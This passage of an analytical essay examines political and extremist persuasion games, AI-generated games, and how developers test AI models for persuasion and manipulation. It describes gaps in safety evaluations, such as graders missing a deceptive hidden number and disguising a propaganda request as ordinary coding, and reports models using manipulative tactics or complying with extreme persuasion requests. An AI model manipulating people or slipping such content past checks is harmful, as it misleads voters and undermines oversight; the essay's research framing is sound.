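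By 2026, a candidate for governor could have a game without that kind of budget. The Bangor Daily News reported that the campaign of Bobby Charles, a Republican in Maine, used AI to generate one. In it, a cartoon Charles in a flannel shirt throws axes at a tree with a bag marked "Tax Waste" at its base, labelled "For Illegals". The campaign wanted an interactive way to present his platform of cutting taxes and crime.

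Charles never runs out of axes. If throwing them carries no penalty, the game's rules imply that cutting spending has no downside, which is a claim about policy. Few players probably notice, because endless ammunition is common in simple games. A version in which some axes hit a school or a snowplough would make a different argument with nearly the same pictures.

### Campaigners, and a school game that escaped

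Advocacy groups often parody well-known games. In 2008, the animal-rights group PETA released its own version of Cooking Mama, a cheerful game about preparing meals. In PETA's version, the player has to pluck and gut a turkey. Like the clicking in the cotton game, the action imitates the work, so it may well disgust players. But it can't show them how the turkey lived, which is a large part of PETA's case. A parody like this may also reach more people through news coverage than through play.

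Governments make games about politics too. The British interior ministry funded Pathways, an online game for secondary schools in northeast England, as part of Prevent, its programme against radicalisation. The game depicts risky behaviour, such as joining banned groups, as a warning, according to The Star's *UK schoolgirl game character Amelia co-opted by far-right* (2026).

A critic writing for UnHerd (2026) played the game several times and found that even the most orthodox choices seemed to end with a referral to Prevent. If so, the rules undercut the lesson, because careful and careless pupils get the same result. One critic's few attempts don't show that every route ends this way. Matteo Bergamini, whose company Shout Out UK created the game, told CNN that a newspaper headline accusing it of treating every teenager as a far-right extremist was misleading.

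One character, a purple-haired schoolgirl called Amelia, has anti-migrant views. In January 2026, far-right accounts adopted her as a heroine and spread AI-generated videos of her. Posts about Amelia on X rose from about 500 a day to over 10,000 within the month, according to an analysis reported in eWeek's *How an AI Goth Girl Became a Political Meme Machine*. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency in her name.

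The makers of Pathways controlled what happened to a player who agreed with Amelia, but they could not control the videos, which kept her face and left out those consequences. The Home Office told CNN that Prevent had diverted nearly 6,000 people from violent ideologies, but that figure covers the whole programme and is not evidence that the game worked.

### The White House Arcade

The White House's *Arcade* (2026) went online on 3 September with five browser games that promote President Trump's policies. Each adapts an old game:

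| Game | Model | What the player does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the Wall | Tetris | Stacks falling blocks into a border wall | The blocks reach the top and zombies get in |
| Rio Run | Snake | Gathers migrants into a chain for deportation | The leader runs into an edge or the chain |
| Supply Line | Tapper | Removes seed oils, additives and packaged food from a lunch line | Too many bad items get through |
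| Trump Savings Tycoon | Duck Hunt | Catches falling gold and savings bonds | Too many hit the ground |
| Flappy Bill | Flappy Bird | Steers an eagle carrying a bill between marble columns | The eagle crashes |

A White House official told ABC News that the administration wanted to tell the story of the president's accomplishments "in a way that resonates with every American" (*White House launches Arcade.gov with computer game that lets players 'deport' migrants*, 2026). The official also said Arcade.gov contrasted "a culture of fun and winning" with the Democrats' "dark socialist vision".

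Build the Wall, the White House version of Tetris, changes what happens to completed rows. In Tetris, they disappear and make room for more blocks. Techdirt's *White House Website Briefly Hosted Racist Tetris Clone Game* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's explanation that in the White House version they stay put, so each block adds to the barrier. This suits the theme of building a wall, but the makers kept the Tetris rule that a full screen means defeat, so every game ends with the message "Border Breached".

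A standard Tetris screen is 10 squares wide and 20 high, and each piece covers four squares. If the White House kept those dimensions, 50 pieces would fill the screen, so even a perfect player would lose by about the fiftieth. Creative Bloq's *The White House's dodgy Tetris copy seems to have hit a wall* (2026) quotes a player who complained of building a wall "all the way to the top" and losing. If a full screen had counted as a win, the lesson would have been the opposite, with the same pictures. Fortune (2026) reports that the Tetris Company made a similar point, noting that the object of the original is to avoid building a wall.

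Rio Run keeps the main rule of Snake, in which each catch makes the chain longer and harder to steer. As an argument, this suggests that mass deportation becomes unmanageable as it succeeds, which can't be what the White House intended. The game's omissions may matter more, because reporters describe no hearing, no appeal and no rule for what happens when a player catches the wrong person, so the game treats everyone on the screen as someone to deport.

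Supply Line comes closest to explaining a policy, because players have to learn which foods the administration approves of. Vegetables, meat and beef tallow may pass, while seed oils may not. But the game doesn't seem to show what any of these foods does to a child, so players have to take the reasons on trust. If the makers swapped the pictures of tallow and seed oil, the game would play the same way and players would learn the opposite.

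The other two games have even less to do with policy. In Trump Savings Tycoon, players snatch money out of the air. Trump Accounts give $1,000 to each child born during the president's term (Kesten, 2026, *White House website debuts 5 retro arcade video games*). A game about them could let players leave the money alone and see it grow to about $2,400 after 18 years at 5% a year, or spend it early and see what they lose. In Flappy Bill, the obstacles to a law are marble columns, so players learn nothing about votes or what the law would do.

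Reason's *In the White House's retro arcade games, the Trump administration always loses* (2026) argues that all five games fail as propaganda because players can only postpone defeat. The wall falls, the seed oils get through, and the bill never arrives. The libertarian magazine jokes that the games teach the futility of government control. This reasoning resembles Frasca's view that a designer can express pessimism by making victory unlikely. But people who know Snake and Tetris expect to lose eventually and judge themselves by their score, so they may not take defeat as a comment on immigration policy.

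The images in Build the Wall convey their message by association, so it comes across even if the wall performs badly in the game. Critics objected most to the zombies, which stand in for people crossing the southern border. Techdirt's writer pointed out that zombie stories justify killing by presenting the victims as no longer human. Amerika Garcia Grewal of Frontera Federation, a migrants' rights group in Texas, said the makers had lost touch with what it means to be human. Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *The White House Releases Racist Video Games* (2026) compares the site to the propaganda of extremist gaming communities.

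Writers also disagree about whether the games are fun. Reason's writer found them "addictively fun", though less satisfying than the originals. Zickgraf (2026), in *Team Trump’s gamer politics are glitching*, doubts that anyone enjoys them and thinks they target men aged 35 to 55 who miss old arcades. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many people played or what they believed afterwards.

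It is also unclear who built the Arcade. Carpenter (2026) asked the White House who made the games while reporting *A Racist Arcade Is The Latest White House Initiative Nobody Asked For*, and ABC News asked about contractors and public money. Neither got an answer. Some people online suspect that AI wrote the games, and Zickgraf thinks it could have done so in an afternoon, but there is no evidence that AI wrote them.

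Build the Wall had disappeared from the site by 8 September, four days after the Tetris Company announced that it had not licensed the game (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *White House Removes ‘Build the Wall’ Game After Tetris Rebuke*). The timing suggests that the White House was worried about copyright. The migrant-catching game stayed up, so the White House seems to have responded to the resemblance to Tetris and not to objections about the treatment of migrants.

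### Extremist games

Researchers at the Global Network on Extremism and Technology counted 155 terrorist, extremist and hate games and modifications dating back to 1982. *The Frontlines of Extremist Games Reach Beyond the Games Themselves* (Abrams and Stern, 2026) cites that count and describes one of the most persistent examples, Fursan al-Aqsa, a shooting game that Nidal Nijm released in 2022.

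On 10 October 2026, Nijm added Yahya Sinwar, a planner of Hamas's 7 October 2023 attack on Israel, as a playable hero. The same update added a mission in Gaza and two weapons modelled on Hamas's own. An earlier addition uses Hamas's name for the 2023 attack, and Nijm invited players to "relive" that day.

Nijm has said that the game supports the Palestinians' right to resist occupation, and that he backs no political organisation and opposes killing civilians. Abrams and Stern contrast these statements with his posts, one of which invites players to hunt "zionists" with a sniper rifle "just like in real life".

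Much of the politics in Fursan al-Aqsa comes from who the hero is. Like America's Army, it rewards players for shooting enemy soldiers, but the enemy is different. Nijm also uses what Frasca calls goal rules. Players earn a title for finishing the last Gaza mission as Sinwar, and another for killing 25 Israeli soldiers with one of the new weapons. These rewards present such acts as admirable, but they give a doubter no reason to change sides.

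Far-right groups have also used games for political persuasion. In Ethnic Cleansing, from the early 2000s, players kill Black, Hispanic and Jewish characters. Such games mostly circulate on extremist websites, which limits their reach. An exception was a German extremist group's Heimat Defender: Rebellion, which appeared on the game store Steam in 2020. Steam restricted it that September, and in December the German authorities put it on a list of media harmful to minors.

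The developer's next game, The Great Rebellion, came out on Steam in 2024 with less obvious symbolism. Its villains represent Black and LGBT people, vaccines and AI fact-checkers. Moderators can quickly spot a banned symbol in a picture, but they have to play or study a game to find out whom it rewards players for defeating.

Abrams and Stern report no measurements of how these games affect players' beliefs. People who seek out a game on an extremist website probably share its views already, so the games may do more to keep supporters interested than to win new ones. Videos of play may spread further than the games themselves. YouTube forbids gaming content that glorifies terrorist attacks, but it hosts many recordings of Fursan al-Aqsa, which people can watch without buying the game. In the SPENT trial, watching a recording made people feel warmer towards the poor at least as much as playing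 did, so banning a game doesn't necessarily remove its influence.

### What generation would add

Game-making is no longer expensive, but the more important change is that these sponsors could try many games quickly. A campaign could publish a game about an opponent's tax plan the morning after a debate. It could also write its own rules instead of borrowing them. The Arcade added policies to five familiar games, so the rules conveyed little about the policies themselves. A coding agent can write a simple model of a housing market or a school budget, which lets the rules express the argument.

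Sponsors may not take that opportunity. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) describes people posting playable demos built with language models. Many of the demos resemble popular shooters such as Call of Duty, and an advantage of familiar rules is that players don't need instructions.

Using AI to generate a game does little to help it find players. Dean's game drew on a campaign that was already popular online, America's Army had the Army's advertising budget, and the Arcade is on one of the best-known websites in the world. A local group could now afford to make a game but would still have to persuade strangers to click on it. Cheaper production also means more competition. Plunkett (2026), in *Why Are Games Hiding Their Blatant AI Usage*, complains that AI-made games are crowding online marketplaces.

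Keeping players is even harder, because a political game competes with games whose makers care only about fun, and any rule that serves its argument may make it duller. In Build the Wall, for example, completed rows stay in place, which Ars Technica found made the game uninteresting.

Players also tend to recognise political games as political, especially on a site with the sponsor's name on it. This may put off opponents before they start, leaving an audience of supporters and journalists. Players who recognise a game's bias can still be persuaded. The students who played September 12th rated it as biased and still shifted towards its view, but they played it as part of a study. A sponsor that wants opponents to play has a reason to hide its name, which much political advertising law exists to prevent.

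### Would the rules catch a false model with true text?

The tax game is a useful test of these limits. Its on-screen text is true, but a hidden number makes higher taxes ruin the city. Suppose a campaign group generates this game with a number it knows is unrealistic and releases it before an election.

The European Union's AI Act looks like the most direct obstacle. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that help courts interpret the Act, mentions virtual reality because it gives more control over what people see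 and hear.

A false hidden number in a game could count as a deceptive technique, even if all the text is true. But a finished browser game that only evaluates a fixed formula is probably not an AI system under the Act, even if an AI wrote the formula. The ban covers a game more clearly if a language model or world model runs it during play. A regulator would still have to show significant harm, and it is unclear whether a changed opinion about taxes, or even a changed vote, is enough. The recital doesn't remove these conditions for headset scenes.

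The Act also treats AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. The resulting duties, which include managing risks and keeping records, phase in later than the ban. They could help an inspector examine a campaign's AI game master, but they probably wouldn't apply to a game that runs without AI either. A separate duty to disclose deepfakes covers realistic fake images, sound and video, so it wouldn't require a campaign to disclose a false number in a game about a cartoon city.

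AI developers' rules can apply earlier, when someone asks for the game. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. The previous month, Anthropic had narrowed a broader ban to focus on deceptive political activity and the targeting of voters. The tax game would break a ban on campaigning even if its number were accurate, but whether it breaks a ban on deception depends partly on that accuracy.

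Either way, the developer has to recognise that the game is meant for political persuasion. A request for a city game in which people leave when taxes rise could come from a teacher, and it contains no mention of an election. The agent might notice that the rate at which people leave is unusual, but game designers often exaggerate. A group that expects to be refused could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor requests or close an account.

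Plunkett explains that Steam rewrote its policy in January 2026 to require developers to disclose AI-generated material "consumed by players", such as pictures, sound and writing. He says he has lost count of the games with obvious AI images and no disclosure. The policy covers where the material came from, so a developer could comply fully and still include false numbers in a game. If a person drew the art and AI wrote only the code, there might be nothing to disclose. A browser game that spreads by private link doesn't pass through the store.

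Even an honest AI label may not weaken a game's influence. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably make them less persuasive. Those studies used text, but there is no obvious reason a label about a game's artwork would make players doubt the game's economics.

Political advertising law deals mainly with who is speaking and whom they target. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to carry a label and identify their sponsor. The rules cover messages that parties prepare in-house as well as paid advertising, so a campaign game could qualify. They also restrict the use of personal data for targeting, which would make it harder to send renters one version of the tax game and shopkeepers another. But a sponsor who labels the game and sends everyone the same version can still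 use any numbers it chooses in the game.

American law is looser. Federal political committees must state who paid for their public websites, and many states require labels on AI-generated images or recordings of candidates, but neither requirement covers how a game simulates taxpayers. Courts are also wary of punishing political falsehoods. In 2016, a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements, and a disputed estimate of how taxpayers behave would be harder to punish than a plain lie.

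Congress bans government agencies from spending public money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". Auditors have applied the ban to material that hides its government source or is purely partisan. The Arcade doesn't hide its source, and whether it is purely partisan is debatable, but neither test depends on whether the game's rules are accurate. In practice, an outsider who obtains the game and tests it has the best chance of catching a false number. Sponsor labels help journalists decide which games are worth testing.

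### Training people to resist

The other approach is to prepare the audience. Fan and colleagues built LLMimic, an interactive lesson in which the user plays a language model in training. The user predicts the next word in a sentence, then imitates model answers, and finally picks which of two answers would earn a higher reward. A score updates after each choice. Users also see examples of stereotypes and manipulation, and help produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

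In December 2025, the researchers recruited 313 American adults online and analysed data from 274. They randomly assigned participants to either LLMimic, which took about 15 minutes, or an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third promoted certain hotels in a booking system.

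LLMimic users rated their own understanding of AI at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 for the video group, a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower across the three scenarios (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.99). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 42% lower odds doesn't mean 42% fewer people were persuaded. For example, 32.4% of the video group gave in to the agent's request for money with nothing in return, and 42% lower odds would reduce that to about 22%.

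The interval ends just short of 1, which would mean no effect, so the true benefit could be very small. The reason the lesson worked is also unclear. Neither people's ratings of their own understanding nor their trust in AI explained the difference, and trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. LLMimic covered persuasion and the video covered history, so the content may have mattered more than the interaction. Participants knew that no real money was involved, which may have made them more generous than usual.

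LLMimic also made people somewhat less likely to donate to the children's charity. People who become warier of every request can appear better protected, a problem shared by games that teach people to spot fake news. Fan and colleagues see signs of better judgement in how much people paid. Among those who agreed to pay, LLMimic users gave more to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out people who refused, and LLMimic may have changed who agreed.

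All three agents in the trial tried to persuade people through conversation or by featuring certain options, so the trial doesn't show whether LLMimic would protect someone playing the tax game. LLMimic teaches people why a model might produce a biased sentence, but the player of a misleading simulation needs to ask who chose the numbers, which is closer to what Turkle wanted schools to teach.

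## What do tests of AI persuasion measure, and what could they miss?

Few players ask who chose a game's numbers, so it would help if AI developers could tell, before releasing a model, whether it can and will build misleading games. Several developers already run persuasion evaluations, which test how far an AI model can or will change people's beliefs or behaviour. In most of these tests, the model makes its case in writing.

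### Trials with one message or a whole conversation

In the simplest design, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, read one message written by a model, and rate the statement again. A control group gives the same ratings without reading anything persuasive. The model's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings. In a multi-turn trial, people can argue back and the model replies.

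Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used both designs in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, whose experiments covered 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4.5 moved people 3.60 points (52%) further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which implies effects of about 10.5 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

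The researchers also varied the strategy. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. "Deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences, persuaded less than that basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

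A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose which policies to argue about and had paid time to research them. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

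| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models' lead seems to come from how much they can say. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while models produced 294 words almost at once. When researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The models' checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People were poor at noticing false claims.

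Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, talking to a model added about 21 pence to the average donation from a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

### Tests of whether a model tries to manipulate

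A change in ratings doesn't show whether the model persuaded people fairly. Google DeepMind therefore measures both efficacy (how far people change) and propensity (how often the model uses manipulative tactics).

In the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, people first gave their view on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and in another gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

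A second AI model checked the replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false promises. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet on this topic, the two versions did not differ reliably in how many people changed their views or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change. The number of tactics in a transcript is therefore a poor guide to how many people a model persuades.

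The model had its largest effects on investment decisions and its smallest on health. When it was told not to deceive, it strengthened people's beliefs about supplements less often than the cards did.

Other tests measure only whether a model will try to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade on harmful subjects such as radicalisation and recorded whether they tried. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. This kind of test doesn't measure how persuasive a model would be if it complied.

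Testers can also replace the human with another model. In MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI used in 2024, one model has to get another to say a secret codeword without the other guessing the word. In MakeMePay, one model tries to talk another into giving it money. These games are quick to run and have a clear winner, but a model that can trick another model may not be able to trick a person. Akbulut and colleagues argue that such tests can't establish whether a model can manipulate people, because manipulation succeeds only if a human changes their view.

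In the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a model plays text adventure games. The benchmark tests whether the model lies or seeks power in a story, but not whether the model could write a story that changes what people believe.

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns is closer to what a political group might do. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on the company's report for Claude Mythos Preview, the model gets simulated social media tools and has to run a campaign from start to finish, despite moderators and opponents. One scenario is an attempt to suppress voting. Anthropic uses a version of the model trained less to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

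### What developers and the EU have committed to

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe dangers, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025, the company dropped persuasion from the new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three other categories. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate models' persuasive abilities, although recent models had already reached its "medium" risk level.

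OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion wasn't even on the list of risks OpenAI planned to research. Usage rules can deter a campaign, but they don't measure how persuasive a new model is.

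Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current threshold, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers a model that could greatly change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", leading to severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory.

That wording fits a language model running a game, since the player interacts with it on every turn. It fits a finished browser game less well, because the player never interacts with the coding agent that may have written the rules.

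Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. The company recruited 610 people in Britain, who either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not reliably better than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor in both real and simulated conversations. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

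Anthropic also has a "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, and it reports that the version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with fewer refusals scored within the range associated with that threshold. The company cautions that the influence-campaign test relies on simulated conditions and appears saturated, meaning that models already score near the top. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added a test of long conversations about elections, in which the model gave fewer poor responses than its predecessor. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities that xAI assesses.

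In the European Union, the main document is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case, one of which is harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that signatories must develop scenarios for how each risk could arise in the real world.

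These scenarios could include games. Akbulut and colleagues read the code as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, and a game can have the same outcome as a chat. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, officials and developers have discussed testing models in chatbots, in other companies' applications and as agents. Those applications could include a game-making platform, and the agents could include coding agents. But these discussions don't oblige developers to have anyone play a generated game.

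### Tests that go beyond text

In 2024, OpenAI tested how well the voice version of GPT-4o could shift the political opinions of more than 3,800 Americans, using recorded clips and live conversations. The AI's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by people, and its conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with people. Both effects had almost disappeared a week later. GPT-4o is much older than current models, so these results are weak evidence of what current AI voices can do.

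University researchers have gone further by comparing text with other formats. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn tested talking avatars, including the beluga, against a text chatbot. Albrecht and colleagues compared text, voice and an animated face for conversations with a future self, and found that how good the interaction felt predicted the results better than its format did. That finding is a correlation from a small experiment, and people who were already open to the exercise may have both enjoyed the conversation more and changed more.

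The 43-person trial that compared an essay, a chat and a text game comes closest to testing generated games. No developer appears to have published a test in which people play a game that its model wrote.

Researchers who test only text often acknowledge the limit. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a study of persuasive chats about eating habits, notes that results might differ with voices or avatars. Akbulut and colleagues say their studies covered only text. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says Google DeepMind will next study agents and "audio, video, and image inputs". That would be useful, but a generated game is an output of the model, not an input.

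### What a test based on text could miss

**The grader reads only the text.** In the tax game, a hidden number makes higher taxes ruin a city, though every sentence on the screen is true. Akbulut and colleagues calculate propensity as the share of replies that contain at least one manipulative tactic. If the tax game showed 40 calm, neutral messages, it would score 0 out of 40. Giving the grader the game's code as well would help only if its instructions also changed, because a line that sets a number to 2 isn't an appeal to fear or a false promise. The grader would need to work out what the game leads players to believe and then check whether it is true.

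**Fact-checking messages can miss a game's hidden assumptions.** In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract the claims from each message in a conversation, then search the web for evidence. In the tax game, the software would extract something like "some taxpayers leave when taxes rise" and mark it as accurate. It would not check the hidden number, because no message mentions it.

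Counting claims could also understate how persuasive the game is. Suppose the game contains two checkable claims and a fact-heavy chat contains 25. If the 2025 estimate of 0.30 points per claim applied to games, the game would be about 7 points less persuasive than the chat. But that estimate comes from conversations, where persuasion relies mostly on claims. September 12th makes its point mainly through what its missiles do, and it still seemed to shift students' attitudes in a small study.

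**People may play for much longer than a test lasts.** This is a serious problem for tests that use a single message, but less so for the main chat trials, where conversations typically lasted nine to 14 minutes, about as long as the text game in the 43-person trial. The difference in length is greater for games that people return to for weeks, as SimCity players do. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations build on one another, so there is a gap in the evidence on long exposure to chats too.

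**The player's choices determine what the grader sees.** In the tax game, raising taxes can increase revenue when the starting rate is low and reduce it when the starting rate is higher. A grader with only one player's record might therefore conclude that the game is biased for or against taxes.

Chats and games both vary from person to person. A chat transcript contains everything the model told the user, but a record of play leaves out what would have happened if the player had chosen differently, which is part of the game's argument. Testers could cover more choices by having AI models play, but those models may not play as people do. In the public policy studies, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the simulated users behaved differently.

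**A request for a persuasive game can look like ordinary programming.** Kowal and colleagues openly ask a model to persuade someone. But a campaigner can request the tax game as an ordinary city game, so a model that refuses every request for propaganda might still build it. Anthropic also tests whether its coding agents will help with malicious tasks, but those tests might miss a game with bad economics because its code doesn't attack a computer.

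The game could also fall outside the manipulation tests. Akbulut and colleagues study a model that manipulates people itself, and they explicitly exclude the use of models as tools for making manipulative content. Anthropic's influence-campaign test does treat the model as a tool, but it simulates social media platforms, so it wouldn't show whether the model could write a persuasive set of rules for a game.

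Players may not notice what these tests miss. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite research in which people seldom noticed manipulative turns in a conversation, though a warning at the right moment made them less likely to comply. To give such warnings in a game, software would have to recognise the manipulation, which may be harder than in a conversation, where the manipulative sentence is on the screen.

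### The case for relying on text

These gaps matter less if games are less persuasive than chats, and there are good reasons to think they might be. One is that richer formats have often added little. Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) found that political videos were only slightly more persuasive than written versions of the same material. Hackenburg and colleagues cite that result as a reason not to expect too much from moving beyond text. They also cite a study in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

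Chat may already be a stronger format than games. It was much more persuasive than a written message in the 2025 experiments, and in the 43-person trial it made people feel the topic was more important than the text game did. A chatbot can find out why someone disagrees and answer that objection, while the maker of a fixed game has to guess the objection in advance.

In the 2026 experiments, persuasion was more closely linked to the number of claims than to the number of words. Scenery, characters and controls take up much of a game, which leaves less room for factual claims. If the finding holds for games, a text game's greater length would do little to make it more persuasive.

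In those experiments, human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions were also no more effective than those who relied on information. This gives some reason to doubt that a game will persuade people because it tells a moving story.

Text tests could be useful even if some games were very persuasive. A developer mainly wants to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. Knowing which objections people have and what evidence they find convincing helps a model win an argument, and it should also help the model design a persuasive game. If the models that did best in text tests also made the most persuasive games, developers could use the cheaper text tests as a warning for both kinds of persuasion.

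Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, while few people play political games. A developer with a limited budget would therefore be right to test chats first.

### Where that case is weak

The video result is the least relevant part of this argument because viewers can't change what happens in a video or a transcript, though a video can be more vivid. The comparison is useful evidence about headset films and talking avatars, but it doesn't show what happens when people try a policy themselves and watch a simulated city collapse.

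The finding that the chat persuaded people more than the game did has a similar weakness, because that game's rules made no argument. The trial suggests that putting an essay inside a story is a poor way to persuade people, but it didn't test games like September 12th, whose rules make the argument.

It is also unclear whether skill in one format predicts skill in another. Akbulut and colleagues found that even within chat, success in one subject poorly predicted success in others. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. Making a game takes programming skill and a sense of what people enjoy, and a debate tests neither. Simon Willison preferred Claude to GPT-6 Astra for making fun games. That is one person's judgement, but it shows how model rankings could change with the task.

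Developers could also underestimate how persuasive a model can be if they test it without the tools that other people later add. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, a program that predicts which reply will change someone's mind most. They had a small model with downloadable weights write at least 12 replies at each turn and used the one with the highest score. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger model. A campaign with many players could train a similar program to choose between versions of a game, although nobody seems to have published a test of this.

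There is therefore a fairly good case for using text to test how strongly models persuade, but this doesn't address the worry that falsehoods in games are harder to detect. A game could persuade people half as much as a chat and still deserve attention, because a fact-checker can catch a chatbot's false figure but not one hidden in a game's code. If graders learned to read the rules in that code, developers might reasonably decide that games need no special trials with people.

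### What evidence would decide between the views

The most direct evidence would come from having the same model argue for the same contested policy in a conversation and in a game whose rules express the argument. If the games were clearly less persuasive across several policies, developers could treat chat results as an upper limit on how persuasive such games are, but not if the games were equally or more persuasive.

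Researchers would also need to survey people again months later, because an effect that starts out smaller can end up larger. In the 2026 experiments, conversations had an initial effect of 12.9 points, which shrank to 1.9. If a game moved people by 6 points and half of that effect remained, the remaining 3 points would be more than the conversations' 1.9. There is no evidence yet that the effects of games last longer, and the theory that people hold on to conclusions they reach themselves is only a reason to check.

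To find out whether models that persuade well in text also persuade well through games, researchers would have to test many models in both formats. With six models, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.98. With 19 models, the number in the 2025 experiments, the range would be 0.54 to 0.92. Even this narrower range assumes that researchers had measured each model's effect precisely, which would take a great many players.

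Testing detection would be much cheaper because it needs no participants. Researchers could give existing graders and fact-checkers two copies of a game that differ only in a hidden number, and see whether they detect that the two copies teach opposite lessons.

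## How could interactive persuasion be tested?

Researchers have already used most of the methods needed to test persuasive games well, but in separate studies. A single study could combine a trial with human participants, an inspection of the game's rules, and a check on which games an AI model agrees to build.

### One position in several formats

In the proposed trial, a model would argue for the same position on city taxes in a game, an essay and a chat, the three formats from the 43-person sustainability trial. A fourth group would play an unrelated game, like the number puzzle that Anderson and colleagues used alongside September 12th. This control game would need to be chosen carefully. In a doctoral thesis, Wiwad compared an online poverty simulation with Monopoly, whose rules about rent and bankruptcy could also affect how players think about poverty.

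The persuasive formats should contain the same facts and take the same time, but people may read in three minutes what takes 12 minutes to play. Padding the essay would change its content, so essay readers could instead do the number puzzle for nine minutes first. Everyone would then spend 12 minutes in total and answer questions straight after the persuasive part.

A single game could be unusually good or bad, so the model should generate perhaps twenty examples of each format. The trial should also cover several policies and countries. Akbulut and colleagues ran their manipulation studies in Britain, the United States and India, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries showed a reliable difference.

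### Changing only the rules

A fifth group would play a copy of the tax game with the same words and pictures but a different value of e, the hidden number that sets how readily taxpayers leave. For example, e could be 2 in one version and 0.625 in the other. If the two groups ended up with different beliefs about taxes, the difference would have to come from the rules.

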